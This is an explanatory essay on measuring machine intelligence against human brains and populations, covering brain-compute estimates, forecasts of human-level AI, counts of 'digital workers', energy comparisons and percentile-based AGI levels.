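# Human Brains and Human Populations as Scales for Machine Intelligence

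## What it means to measure a machine against people

People most often describe an artificial intelligence (AI) system's abilities by comparing it with humans. Engineers estimate how many brains' worth of computing a machine performs. Test designers give the same questions to people and programs and compare the scores. Forecasters write about "human-level" AI and about machines that might one day outdo humanity as a whole. All of them use reference scales, meaning scales whose units or marks come from something familiar, in this case human brains or human performance.

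Researchers have compared machines with people since the field began. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives some practical reasons for doing so. Most of us have a fair sense of what a person can and cannot do, but almost no sense of what a hundred trillion operations per second means. The comparison also matters to employers, who want to know whether a machine does a task as well as the worker before automating it, and to policymakers, who have to judge the risk of what a system could do in the wrong hands or on its own. Sellers of steam engines once compared their machines with horses for similar reasons. In 1702 the inventor Thomas Savery pointed out that an engine matching two horses at work could replace the ten or twelve that an owner had to keep, since horses need rest.

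Saying that a machine performs at "human level" means nothing until one specifies which people, on which task, and under which conditions. GPQA Diamond, for example, is a set of PhD-level science questions. Experts in the relevant subjects average about 70% on it, Romero and colleagues report, and leading models have passed them. A program that scored 60% would be below human level if the comparison were with those experts, but well above it if the comparison were with the general public.

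### A unit, a norm and a limit

People play three roles in these comparisons. A person can serve as a unit of measurement, as when someone says a computer has the processing power of one brain or of a thousand. Human scores can serve as a norm, a range of results within which the machine is ranked, say ahead of nine test-takers in ten. And people can serve as a ceiling, a level of performance that machines supposedly cannot pass.

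Horsepower shows how little a unit has to do with a limit. In the 1780s James Watt wanted to sell steam engines to customers who used horses, and so needed a figure for what a horse could do. He reckoned that a horse turned a mill wheel of 12-foot radius 144 times an hour, or 2.4 times a minute, pulling with a force of 180 pounds. The work done each minute is then

2.4 × 2π × 12 feet × 180 pounds ≈ 32,600 foot-pounds,

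where a foot-pound is the work of lifting one pound by one foot. Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton settled on 33,000. Other engineers' estimates ran from about 23,000 to 44,000, and at the Iowa State Fair in 1925 a horse delivered nearly 15 horsepower for a few seconds. So the unit matched real horses only loosely. That hardly mattered, because once everyone used the same number, buyers could compare engines with horses and with one another.

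Engineers measured engines in horsepower without treating the horse as an upper bound, and the engines of the Victorian warship HMS Monarch developed 7,842 horsepower. In *Unbridled mental power*, Hernández-Orallo (2019) compares AI with the engine, writing that the machine is set to rival the mind as the engine rivalled the horse. The comparison works well for units but less well for intelligence in general. Power is a single physical quantity that engineers can state in watts (one horsepower is about 746 watts) without referring to horses, but intelligence has no agreed equivalent of the watt. Buyers also couldn't tell from a horsepower rating whether an engine could do the other things horses do, such as find the way home.

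Arithmetic was once measured in human labor too. Before electronic machines, "computers" were people who calculated by hand for a living, and by 1944 about half of them were women. One wartime contractor called 1,000 hours of their work a "kilogirl", according to Smithsonian Magazine. The US Army used ENIAC, an early electronic computer, to calculate artillery tables. A skilled person with a desk calculator needed about 20 hours to compute a 60-second trajectory, while ENIAC needed 30 seconds, according to the American Physical Society. At that rate, ENIAC was 2,400 times as fast as a person on this task and could do a kilogirl of work in 25 minutes.

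Describing the same machine by a norm, its rank among people, loses most of that information. ENIAC could multiply 360 pairs of ten-digit numbers in a second, which puts it ahead of every human being, but a machine a thousand times faster would have the same rank. The speed of the best human calculator was plainly not a limit on how fast a machine could calculate. ENIAC's ability to compute as many trajectories as 2,400 people also does not show where it would rank among people at any other task.

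In chess, using the human brain as a unit gives the opposite result from using human players as a norm. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that matching overall human behaviour would take about 100 million MIPS (million instructions per second). Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, processed chess moves at a speed equivalent to 3 million MIPS, according to a copy of Moravec's paper credited to the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. By these figures, Deep Blue had about one thirtieth of the computing power needed to match a person overall, yet it ranked above the best human chess player.

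Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, argued that it is plausible that Kasparov, but hardly anyone else, can apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. On that reading, the match supports the estimate of the brain's power. This is rather generous to the estimate, because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency independently, and if Deep Blue had won with a tenth of a brain's computing power, an efficiency of one tenth would have sounded about as plausible. The match does establish that a machine can have far less computing power than one brain, by a respectable estimate, and still beat everyone at a task.

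The unit also depends on what one counts. A scale from the Foresight Institute rates machines by the power of ten of their instructions per second, so a classic Macintosh gets 5.5 and Deep Blue, for chess only, gets 12.5. A person doing sums with pencil and paper gets about minus two. But the brain has up to 10¹¹ neurons, each with up to 10⁴ connections and firing up to 100 times a second, which gives up to 10¹⁷ signals per second. The same person therefore rates about minus two when one counts finished sums and 17 when one counts signals between nerve cells, a difference of nineteen powers of ten.

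Some tasks do have a limit that people have already reached. In *Superintelligent*, Yudkowsky gives the example of tic-tac-toe, where a careful player never loses and no machine can play better. He grades performance within a domain as subhuman, par-human, weakly superhuman, strongly superhuman or optimal. The first four grades compare performance with that of people, while "optimal" means the best the task allows. People can reach the optimum in tic-tac-toe because the game is so small. Chess also has an optimum, perfect play, but Kasparov's games as world champion gave no reason to think he was anywhere near it.

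If a machine beats the best person at a task, human performance is not the ceiling for that task. A machine's failure to beat people does not show that human performance is the ceiling, because the failure may be due to the machine's own limits.

### Why "twice as intelligent" needs a true zero

ENIAC was 2,400 times as fast as a person, but whether a machine could be twice as intelligent as a person depends on what kind of scale intelligence has. The usual classification of scales comes from the psychologist Stevens. In the 1930s, a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science debated for seven years whether anyone could measure human sensation, and could not agree. Stevens (1946) replied in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* that there are several kinds of measurement, and that each supports some statements and not others.

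An ordinal scale gives only an order. On the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, a mineral rated 6 scratches one rated 5, but the step from 5 to 6 need not equal the step from 9 to 10. On an interval scale, such as Celsius temperature, equal steps mean equal differences, but the zero is set by convention. A ratio scale, such as length, weight or duration, also has a true zero, where there is none of the quantity.

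Only a ratio scale gives sense to "twice". An object at 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one at 30, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* points out, and a change of units shows why. In Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 140 and 86, a ratio of about 1.6. On the Kelvin scale, which starts from absolute zero, they are about 333 and 303, and the hotter object is only some 10% hotter. Stevens put the point in terms of the renumberings that leave a scale still doing its job:

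- ordinal: any renumbering that keeps the order;
- interval: x′ = ax + b, with a positive, which may move the zero;
- ratio: x′ = ax, with a positive, which may not.

A claim about measurements is meaningful only if no renumbering that the scale permits would change whether it is true. Multiplying every value by a constant doesn't change whether one value is twice another, but adding a constant to every value can.

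Ratios between IQ scores depend on the scale test makers choose. By convention, they set the average at 100 and the standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) at 15, so someone who scores 140 seems twice as intelligent as someone who scores 70. If they had chosen an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, the same two people would score about 767 and 300, and the first would seem more than two and a half times as intelligent as the second. Stevens placed intelligence below interval scales, on ordinal scales that "try to approximate interval scales", and saw no need to define zero intelligence. Psychologists can compare people with one another without a zero, but calling a machine ten times as intelligent as a person requires one.

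Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complain that people who apply Stevens's scheme ignore both the old objections to it and decades of progress in data analysis. *On measurement scales neither ordinal nor interval* argues that the division between those two types is too crude. Researchers routinely average ordinal scores, and Stevens conceded that this is often informative. But even if the division is made less strict, intelligence still has no zero point, so these objections do not justify calling a machine "twice as intelligent" as a person.

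Many quantities related to intelligence do have true zeros and can be measured on ratio scales. They include operations per second, hours of work, number of copies, and the share of humanity that passes a test, which is what a world-population scale measures. A writer who says that a machine is a thousand times more intelligent than a person may well mean one of these. Naming the quantity makes the claim meaningful, though usually less impressive.

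It is hard even to rank machines and people by general intelligence. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) imagine dividing all thinking into types of task, weighting each type, and combining a system's scores into a single number. Another set of weights would be about as defensible and could give a very different number. If a machine is better than a person at arithmetic but worse at conversation, the choice of weights determines which ranks higher overall. This is a serious objection to any single scale on which machines approach and then surpass people, but a much weaker one to comparisons on one stated task.

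### Superintelligence and its three forms

Much of the present meaning of "superintelligence" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly every area, from social skills and wisdom to creative work in science. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote a similar definition from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*: an intellect whose cognitive performance greatly exceeds that of humans "in virtually all domains of interest".

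Both definitions use people as a demanding norm. A system that is superhuman only at chess, meaning better at it than the best person, falls far short of qualifying. Requiring breadth also avoids most of the problem of how to weight different abilities, such as chess and conversation, because a machine that is far ahead in nearly every domain ranks first under almost any set of weights. The phrases "virtually all" and "of interest" remain somewhat vague, since what is of interest depends on people.

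Companies and the scientific community are not superintelligences under Bostrom's 1998 definition, even though they can do things that no individual can. Bostrom excluded them because they are not intellects and because they do much worse than one brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

The 2014 book distinguishes three forms that a superintelligence might take. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. *Collective superintelligence*, an Effective Altruism Forum wiki entry by Leo and Pablo, adds that the whole must far outperform any existing cognitive system across a wide range of general fields, which present-day companies do not do. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people in practice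 cannot do at all, much as humans can do tasks that other animals cannot. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, compares the three forms to becoming a better baker by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better ones.

The forms differ in how they scale. The guide suggests that a person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching side by side would be only a little quicker than one. Speed and headcount both have true zeros, so "ten times" makes sense for either, but ten times as many people need not produce ten times the result. In the discussion under the guide, one reader claimed, from four lists of significant advances, that advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. Others answered that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries.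 The reader had not put the data online, and a count of famous discoveries could not settle the disagreement anyway, but on either account, discoveries did not increase in proportion to the number of researchers.

Quality is harder to quantify. According to the guide, there is no obvious way to multiply it by a factor, partly because a mind can improve in quality in several ways. A machine that solves problems no person has solved is beyond the human norm on those problems, but neither the number of brains nor the spread of human scores can measure how far beyond.

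## One brain, or all brains, as a unit of computing power

Measuring a machine's computing power in brains requires a figure for the computing power of one brain. This can't be measured directly because neurons don't carry out instructions that can be counted. Researchers have estimated it by scaling up from the computing power needed to imitate a piece of the brain, by dividing the brain's energy supply by the energy each nerve signal uses, or by counting the signals that pass between cells. Their results differ by several powers of ten.

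### Estimates for one brain

Moravec's figure of 100 million MIPS, which made Deep Blue worth a thirtieth of a person, comes from the eye. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs already did something similar. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

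100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 10⁹ instructions per second,

or 1,000 MIPS. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, and multiplying by that gives 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second. The multiplication assumes that all brain tissue does as much computing, volume for volume, as the retina. Moravec was also estimating what a very efficient program would need. The total leaves only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, probably too few to simulate one, so the program would have to imitate neurons in groups of a thousand or so.

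Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, had started from the brain's energy supply. An impulse travels along an insulated nerve fibre by jumping between gaps in the insulation, which lie about a millimetre apart. At each jump, a stretch of membrane discharges and recharges like a capacitor. With a capacitance of 9 × 10⁻¹³ farads and a voltage of 0.11 volts, one jump costs

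½ × 0.11² × 9 × 10⁻¹³ ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules.

Merkle estimated that the brain consumes 25 watts and reduced the figure to 10, since much of the energy does not go into computing. Ten watts can power at most 2 × 10¹⁵ jumps per second.

To convert jumps into operations at synapses, the connections between neurons, Merkle needed the average distance between synapses, which textbooks did not normally give. He estimated it from the time a person takes to recognise an image, about a tenth of a second. In that time a signal can cross at most 100 synapses, at a millisecond each, and it probably travels about 100 millimetres. That gives one synapse per millimetre, so one jump counts as roughly one synapse operation. The method is ingenious, but the result depends heavily on one guess about one signal.

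One cross-check multiplies 10¹⁵ synapses by 10 impulses a second to get 10¹⁶ operations a second. Another scales up from the retina by number of cells, rather than by volume as Moravec did, and gets 10¹² to 10¹⁴. Merkle settled on 10¹³ to 10¹⁶. The calculations count different things (jumps along a fibre, signals across a synapse and additions in the retina), so their rough agreement only weakly supports any of them.

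Merkle was already comparing computers to populations, too, writing that a desktop computer capable of 10²⁵ gate operations per second would, with the right software, have the abilities of "a billion to a trillion human beings". Dividing 10²⁵ by estimates of 10¹⁶ and 10¹³ operations per second for one brain gives a billion and a trillion. But a gate operation handles only a bit or two, and a single addition takes many of them, so the division overstates how many people the machine equals.

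Carlsmith (2020) made a much more thorough attempt for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulting more than 30 experts and comparing four methods. Carlsmith measured computing power in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers performed each second.

Carlsmith gave most weight to an estimate based on counting signals. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and a typical neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, much less often than Merkle assumed, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses each second. If the effect of each signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. This range holds only if it also covers the computation needed for learning, and if the brain's other kinds of signalling, many of them slower or less precise, add little.

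Another method, Moravec's, scales up from the retina, a part that machines can imitate. Carlsmith objects that the retina does more than detect edges and movement. For example, it also anticipates motion and adapts to different lighting. Neural networks that predict the retina's output need perhaps 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the retina alone, which implies 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ for the brain. Moravec's retina figure, with the same range of scaling factors, implies 10¹² to 10¹⁵, so estimates from this method can differ by up to eight powers of ten.

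Carlsmith's remaining two methods use the brain's energy budget and its internal signal traffic. The first derives an upper bound from the energy budget and the Landauer limit, the minimum energy physically required to erase information. The second, which Carlsmith treats only briefly, makes an estimate from the traffic of signals within the brain. Carlsmith concludes that it is more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to do what a brain does, and puts the chance that the task requires more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10%.

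In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), a summary of the work, Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a bridge by studying an old one. If the old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 bricks are enough, though a better design might use fewer. If the old bridge is steel, we can't say how many bricks it is "equivalent" to without saying what the comparison is for. Similarly, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would probably be enough to perform the brain's tasks, given the right software. People who express a machine's computing power as a number of brains treat this figure as the brain's own speed for convenience.

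### How forecasters turned brains into dates

Moravec expected humanlike machines to make economic sense only once their hardware cost about $1,000. In 1998 the largest supercomputers ran at a few million MIPS and cost tens of millions of dollars. Moravec extrapolated the fall in the price of computing and predicted that cheap machines with the computing power of a human brain would arrive in the 2020s.

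The inventor Ray Kurzweil made a similar calculation in the 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, assuming a larger brain. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He projected that $1,000 would buy that much computing power around 2023, and as much as that of the whole human race, which he took to be ten billion brains, around 2049.

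The accuracy of these forecasts depends on which estimate of the brain's computing power one uses. In 2020, by Carlsmith's figures, an Nvidia V100 chip performed up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and cost about $10,000, so computing power equal to Moravec's estimate of the brain cost ten times the target price. Analysts now count AI hardware in units of a later Nvidia chip, the H100, which performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second on paper, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. One H100 equals about twenty brains by Moravec's estimate, two by Carlsmith's central figure, and a tenth of a brain by Kurzweil's. Since each chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, matching Kurzweil's estimate of one brain costs a few hundred times his 2023 target.

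Kurzweil's broader prediction has fared better. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, judged that machine intelligence is starting to exceed that of humans "in transformative ways", as Kurzweil predicted, but that the intelligence these methods produce is "not directly comparable" to the human kind. Hardware with a brain's worth of computing power did become available at about the time these machines appeared, but somebody also had to produce the software.

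Moravec and Kurzweil knew this and offered further arguments about software. Machine learning lets forecasters quantify part of the problem, since training uses computing power and data to produce software that nobody could write by hand. Training a model takes far more computing power than using it once. ResNet-152, an image classifier that Carlsmith cites, needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture and took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much.

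In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith at Open Philanthropy, forecast when somebody could afford to train a model capable of transforming the economy. Cotra used the brain estimates to guess how large a model would have to be to do what people do, and then considered several ways to guess how much computing its training would take. The lowest guess was the computing a brain does while growing up, about 10²⁴ FLOP, and the highest was the computing done by every nervous system in the history of evolution, about 10⁴¹ FLOP. Cotra combined these guesses with projections of chip prices, algorithms and budgets, and gave even odds that somebody could afford the training by about 2050. In 2022 Cotra moved that date to about 2040.

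The brain's speed is one of the smaller uncertainties in this kind of forecast. Carlsmith's main range spans four powers of ten, while the amounts of computing in one childhood and in all of evolution differ by seventeen. Developers have since trained models with far more computing than the childhood figure but a tiny fraction of the evolutionary one, and those models carry out research projects, as Pachocki describes.

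### Training runs and data centres, counted in people

If one brain is equivalent to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, thirty years of its activity (about 9.5 × 10⁸ seconds) comes to roughly 10²⁴ FLOP. For all 8.2 billion people, thirty years comes to about 8 × 10³³ FLOP.

In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had each taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). That figure includes the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), though a commenter there noted that the largest models may still have exceeded it. About 100 human brains would perform 10²⁶ operations in 30 years, and the brains of all living people would together perform that many in 12 seconds.

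Liang (2026) reported in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that the largest sites had about 12 million H100 equivalents in July 2026, roughly 27% of the AI computing deployed worldwide. That implies about 44 million H100 equivalents worldwide, with a theoretical peak of 8.7 × 10²² operations per second. At 10¹⁵ operations per second per brain, the world's AI chips match the computing power of 87 million brains, or about 1% of humanity.

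All of these results move in step with the figure for one brain:

| | Brain = 10¹³ FLOP/s | Brain = 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | Brain = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirty years of one brain | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| A 10²⁶ FLOP training run, in thirty-year lives | 10,000 | 100 | 1 |
| Time for all living people to do 10²⁶ FLOP | 20 minutes | 12 seconds | 0.12 seconds |
| Installed AI computing, mid-2026, in brains | 8.7 billion | 87 million | 870,000 |

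AI hardware already has more computing power than all human brains combined if we use the low end of Carlsmith's range for a single brain, but only about as much as the brains of one large city if we use the high end. Anyone who claims that machines have passed humanity's computing power, or are nowhere near it, is relying on a particular estimate for the brain, whether or not they say so.

The uncertainty affects forecasts less than its size suggests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the world's stock of AI computing tripled in 2025. At that rate, the stock would match the computing power of all human brains in about four years if each brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and in a little over eight if each performs 10¹⁷. A hundredfold error therefore shifts the date by about four years. Forecasters could accept such wide ranges for this reason, although the argument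 fails if growth slows.

The comparison between training and lifetimes is flawed in a different way, because every person has to learn to talk, count and read separately. Most of humanity's 8 × 10³³ FLOP therefore goes into learning the same things over again, while a developer trains a model once and then copies it. Moravec noted in 1998 that every copy of a trained program is "born" fully educated. So the ratio of 10²⁶ to 8 × 10³³ does not mean that a model has learned about a hundred-millionth of what humanity has. The thirty-year figure also leaves out what evolution built into the child's brain before birth, whereas a model starts from random numbers and learns from text that people have already written.

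Training compute has also become a poor guide to a model's ability. Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan, as 机器之心 reported, thinks better algorithms have driven so much of recent progress that a developer might stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. Each of that developer's models would be trained with at most a hundred human lifetimes of brain computation, yet the models would keep improving. Total compute would still matter, because developers also use a lot of it to run experiments and generate training data.

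Output also does not follow operations per second very closely once a model is in use. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold over the year examined, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A count of brains by FLOP/s would have shown only the 2.6-fold growth.

### The power use of all brains

Comparing brains and chips by electrical power avoids the question of what counts as an operation. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so 8.2 billion brains use

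20 × 8.2 × 10⁹ = 1.64 × 10¹¹ watts,

or 164 gigawatts. The United States consumes about 4,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of some 460 gigawatts, so all human thought runs on roughly a third of the power of the American grid.

AI so far uses much less power than humanity's brains do. In early 2026 the world's AI chips had the computing power of more than 15 million H100s and needed over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Data centres of all kinds used 4.4% of US electricity in 2023, or about 20 gigawatts, and AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026) cites a government-backed projection that they will use 6.7% to 12% by 2028. At present US consumption, 12% would be 55 gigawatts, a third of what humanity's brains use.

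Whether brains or chips are more energy-efficient again depends on the estimate of the brain's computing power. Ten gigawatts spread over 15 million H100 equivalents is about 670 watts each, or 340 watts per brain's worth of computing if a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The brain uses about 20 watts, which would make it about 17 times as efficient as the chips. At 10¹³ FLOP/s, the chips would need only 3.4 watts per brain, less than the brain itself uses, and at 10¹⁷ they would need 34 kilowatts. The comparison also uses the chips' rated speed, which they rarely reach, and leaves out the rest of the human body, which brings a resting person's consumption to around 100 watts.

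### Counting workers instead of brains

In the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, popularised a less technical unit that combines number, speed and ability, the "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Amodei imagined a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. The computers used to train it could run millions of copies, each working at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed.

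Amodei predicts that such a country might compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He expects only a tenfold speedup from millions of geniuses because cells take time to grow, data is scarce and clinical trials need people.

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimated the size of a digital workforce from data on OpenAI in 2025. The calculation counts tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes.

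1. OpenAI had around 480,000 H100 equivalents for running models, enough for about 10²⁵ FLOP a day. At 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, that allows very roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. A separate estimate from the number of ChatGPT messages gave about 20 trillion, and Epoch AI took 19 trillion as its central figure.
2. People think at about 380 words a minute. Over an eight-hour day that comes to some 240,000 tokens, and dividing 19 trillion by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers.
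3. A model's token may be worth less than a person's, however. On software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens, or 800,000 to 8 million for a working day. Dividing by those figures gives 2.4 to 24 million workers.

Epoch AI combined the two conversions to estimate that there were 7 million digital workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. These count as workers only for tasks the models can already do. For comparison, the world's largest employer has 2.1 million staff, and the global working population is in the billions.

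Counting brains gives a far smaller workforce on the same hardware. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain running all day performs 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so 10²⁵ FLOP a day is enough for only about 100,000 brains. Epoch AI describes this as 500 times fewer than its own estimate, but 7 million divided by 100,000 is 70. Either way, a model that can do an hour of debugging evidently uses much less computing than a human brain would in the same hour by Carlsmith's estimate. That estimate could still be right, because a programmer's brain also processes vision, maintains balance and runs the body while debugging.

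Other conversions give different workforce sizes. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a post on the personal blog 01.me, estimated that there were 6.8 million AI workers worldwide, about as many as Epoch AI had estimated for OpenAI alone some months earlier. The post assumed that a digital employee produces 57.6 million tokens in a 160-hour month, about twelve times what Epoch AI's thinking-speed figure implies. *Compute as People*, by caseymilkweed, estimated that an H100 does an hour of expert work in half an hour. At that rate, 44 million H100 equivalents would do the work of 88 million experts at any given moment. That is close to the number of brains at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain, but only because both conversions happen to equate one chip with two people.

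Calling the agents in these calculations "digital workers" also understates how much supervision they need. Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's finding that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took its agents four to eight hours. People still set the research priorities and judged which results to pursue. If 7 million digital workers need frequent help from a few thousand employees, they will spend much of their time waiting for it.

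### Do minds add up?

In 1999 Kasparov played a game of chess over the internet against anyone who wanted to join, and more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries did. They had about a day to vote on each move, with advice from a panel of strong young players, and they debated the position on a public message board. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and said afterwards that he had put more effort into this game than into any other.

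The World lost despite outnumbering Kasparov 50,000 to one. It played far better than its average member could have, but much of the improvement came from a few people. One of the advisers, the fifteen-year-old Irina Krush, coordinated a large part of the analysis, and for most of the game the voters chose the moves she recommended. Kasparov also read the World's message board, an advantage a lone opponent does not usually have. One game cannot establish how much skill a group gains by adding people, but it shows that the gain can be small for the group's size when the group has to settle on a single answer and most members cannot tell which proposal is best.

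Other work adds up perfectly. Fifty thousand people translating fifty thousand letters finish almost fifty thousand times as fast as one, because no translator has to wait for another. Most projects lie somewhere between the letters and the chess game, and a formula from computer engineering, Amdahl's law, describes the effect. If a share s of a job has to happen in sequence and N workers can divide the rest, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

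1 / (s + (1 − s)/N).

Suppose that 5% of a research project consists of steps that have to wait for earlier ones. Ten workers then finish about 7 times as fast as one, a thousand workers 19.6 times, and 7 million workers just under 20 times. Beyond the first few hundred workers, the only way to finish much sooner is to speed up the sequential steps. A machine that thinks faster can shorten the steps that consist of thinking, but not the ones that consist of waiting for a cell culture. These estimates are optimistic because they ignore the time spent on coordination. Ten people form 45 pairs who might need to talk to each other, and a thousand people form almost half a million.

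Copies of one model can pass on what they learn, and Epoch AI suggests that millions of them could accumulate knowledge much more quickly than people do. But they also tend to make the same mistakes, which makes them less useful as second opinions. If N advisers make errors with an average correlation of r, averaging their estimates is only as good as averaging N / (1 + (N − 1)r) independent ones. A thousand copies can do a thousand separate jobs, but if their errors have a correlation of one half, averaging their estimates is only about as good as averaging two independent ones.

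### Would outthinking humanity take too much energy?

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, use the human population as a unit in order to argue that superintelligence is out of reach for present-day chips. A superintelligence, they reason, would have to surpass the organised efforts of many people, and computers are so wasteful compared with brains that no country could power it. Their equation is

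E = E(brain) × f × G × s,

where E(brain) is the brain's power, f is how many times more energy a computer needs for the same thinking, G is the number of people to surpass, and s is the margin. They set the brain at 12 watts. For G they take 8 million, supposing that 1% of humanity spends a tenth of its time planning and coordinating. The margin is 3, because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. For f they use 2.7 × 10¹⁴, and the answer comes out at 7.8 × 10²² watts, tens of billions of times the generating capacity of the United States. A far more generous version, with one brain to surpass and a thousandfold gain in efficiency, still needs 10¹³ watts, about eight times US capacity.

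The result depends almost entirely on f, which comes from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate mouse brain tissue in biological detail. Simulating one second of activity in 10 million neurons drew 270 kilowatts for more than eight hours. Stiefel and Coggan scale that up to 2.7 gigawatts for a human brain, then multiply by the simulation's slowdown relative to real time, which they enter as 3 × 10⁵. Eight hours is about 3 × 10⁴ seconds, so this error alone makes the result ten times too large. The efficiency ratio they multiply by the slowdown, 9 × 10⁸, is also too high, since 2.7 gigawatts divided by 12 watts is only about 2 × 10⁸. With both errors corrected, the generous version needs around 230 gigawatts, a fifth of US capacity, and no longer supports their conclusion, though the main version's power requirement remains astronomically large.

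Improvements in chips do little to answer the main version of the argument. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI tripled its data-centre power in both 2024 and 2025 while its computing grew about fourfold a year, so the energy per operation fell by about a quarter annually. That is fast by the standards of most technologies, but closing a gap of tens of billions at that pace would take more than eighty years.

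The value of f is the weaker point. Running the Blue Brain simulation at full human scale and in real time would take about 4 × 10²³ FLOP/s, hundreds of times a level that Carlsmith thinks is less than 10% likely to be needed for the brain's tasks. Stiefel and Coggan argue that any machine with human intelligence must do as much computation as the brain, however clever its program, and they count the chemistry inside each neuron as part of that computation. But only a simulation has to reproduce chemistry that doesn't matter to the task. A machine built to do the task can leave it out, just as ENIAC calculated faster than people without simulating any part of a person.

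Stiefel and Coggan's equation gives a very different result with the power use of real AI hardware. At 340 watts per brain's worth of computing, three times the computing power of 8 million people takes about 8 gigawatts, less than the world's AI chips were drawing at the start of 2026. If a brain is equivalent to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the figure rises to about 800 gigawatts, two thirds of the generating capacity of the United States. The equation also assumes that the thinking power of minds adds up, although they warn that ten people do not think ten times as much as one.

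## Placing machines on a scale of human performance

A count of brains or workers describes how much work a machine could do, but gives little indication of how good that work would be. Researchers judge quality by giving the machine tasks that people have also attempted. The result depends heavily on which people they include in the comparison and how they score a machine that outperforms all of them.

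### Percentiles of skilled adults

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Levels of AGI*, which grades machines mostly by percentile, the share of a group that a performer beats. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, the usual name for a machine that can do most of the mental work people do.

| Level | Standard |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
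| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

The same levels apply to single tasks and to general ability. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 but lost one of the six games. Morris and colleagues placed it at Virtuoso for chess and kept Superhuman for later programs such as Stockfish. They rated ChatGPT only Emerging for general ability. To be Competent in general, a system has to reach the 50th percentile on most cognitive tasks, but they did not specify which tasks.

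The word "skilled" makes the levels harder to reach than they look, because it restricts which people a machine is compared with. Morris and colleagues would compare a machine's English writing only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. Suppose that one adult in a hundred can read music. A program that reads it about as badly as the worst of them outperforms 99% of all adults but almost none of the skilled ones. It would be a Virtuoso if the comparison included all adults, but it is not even Competent under the actual definition.

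Percentiles also work poorly for very rare skills. If only 50 people in the world can check a certain kind of proof, a machine can't beat 99% of them without beating all 50, so Virtuoso and Superhuman become the same level.

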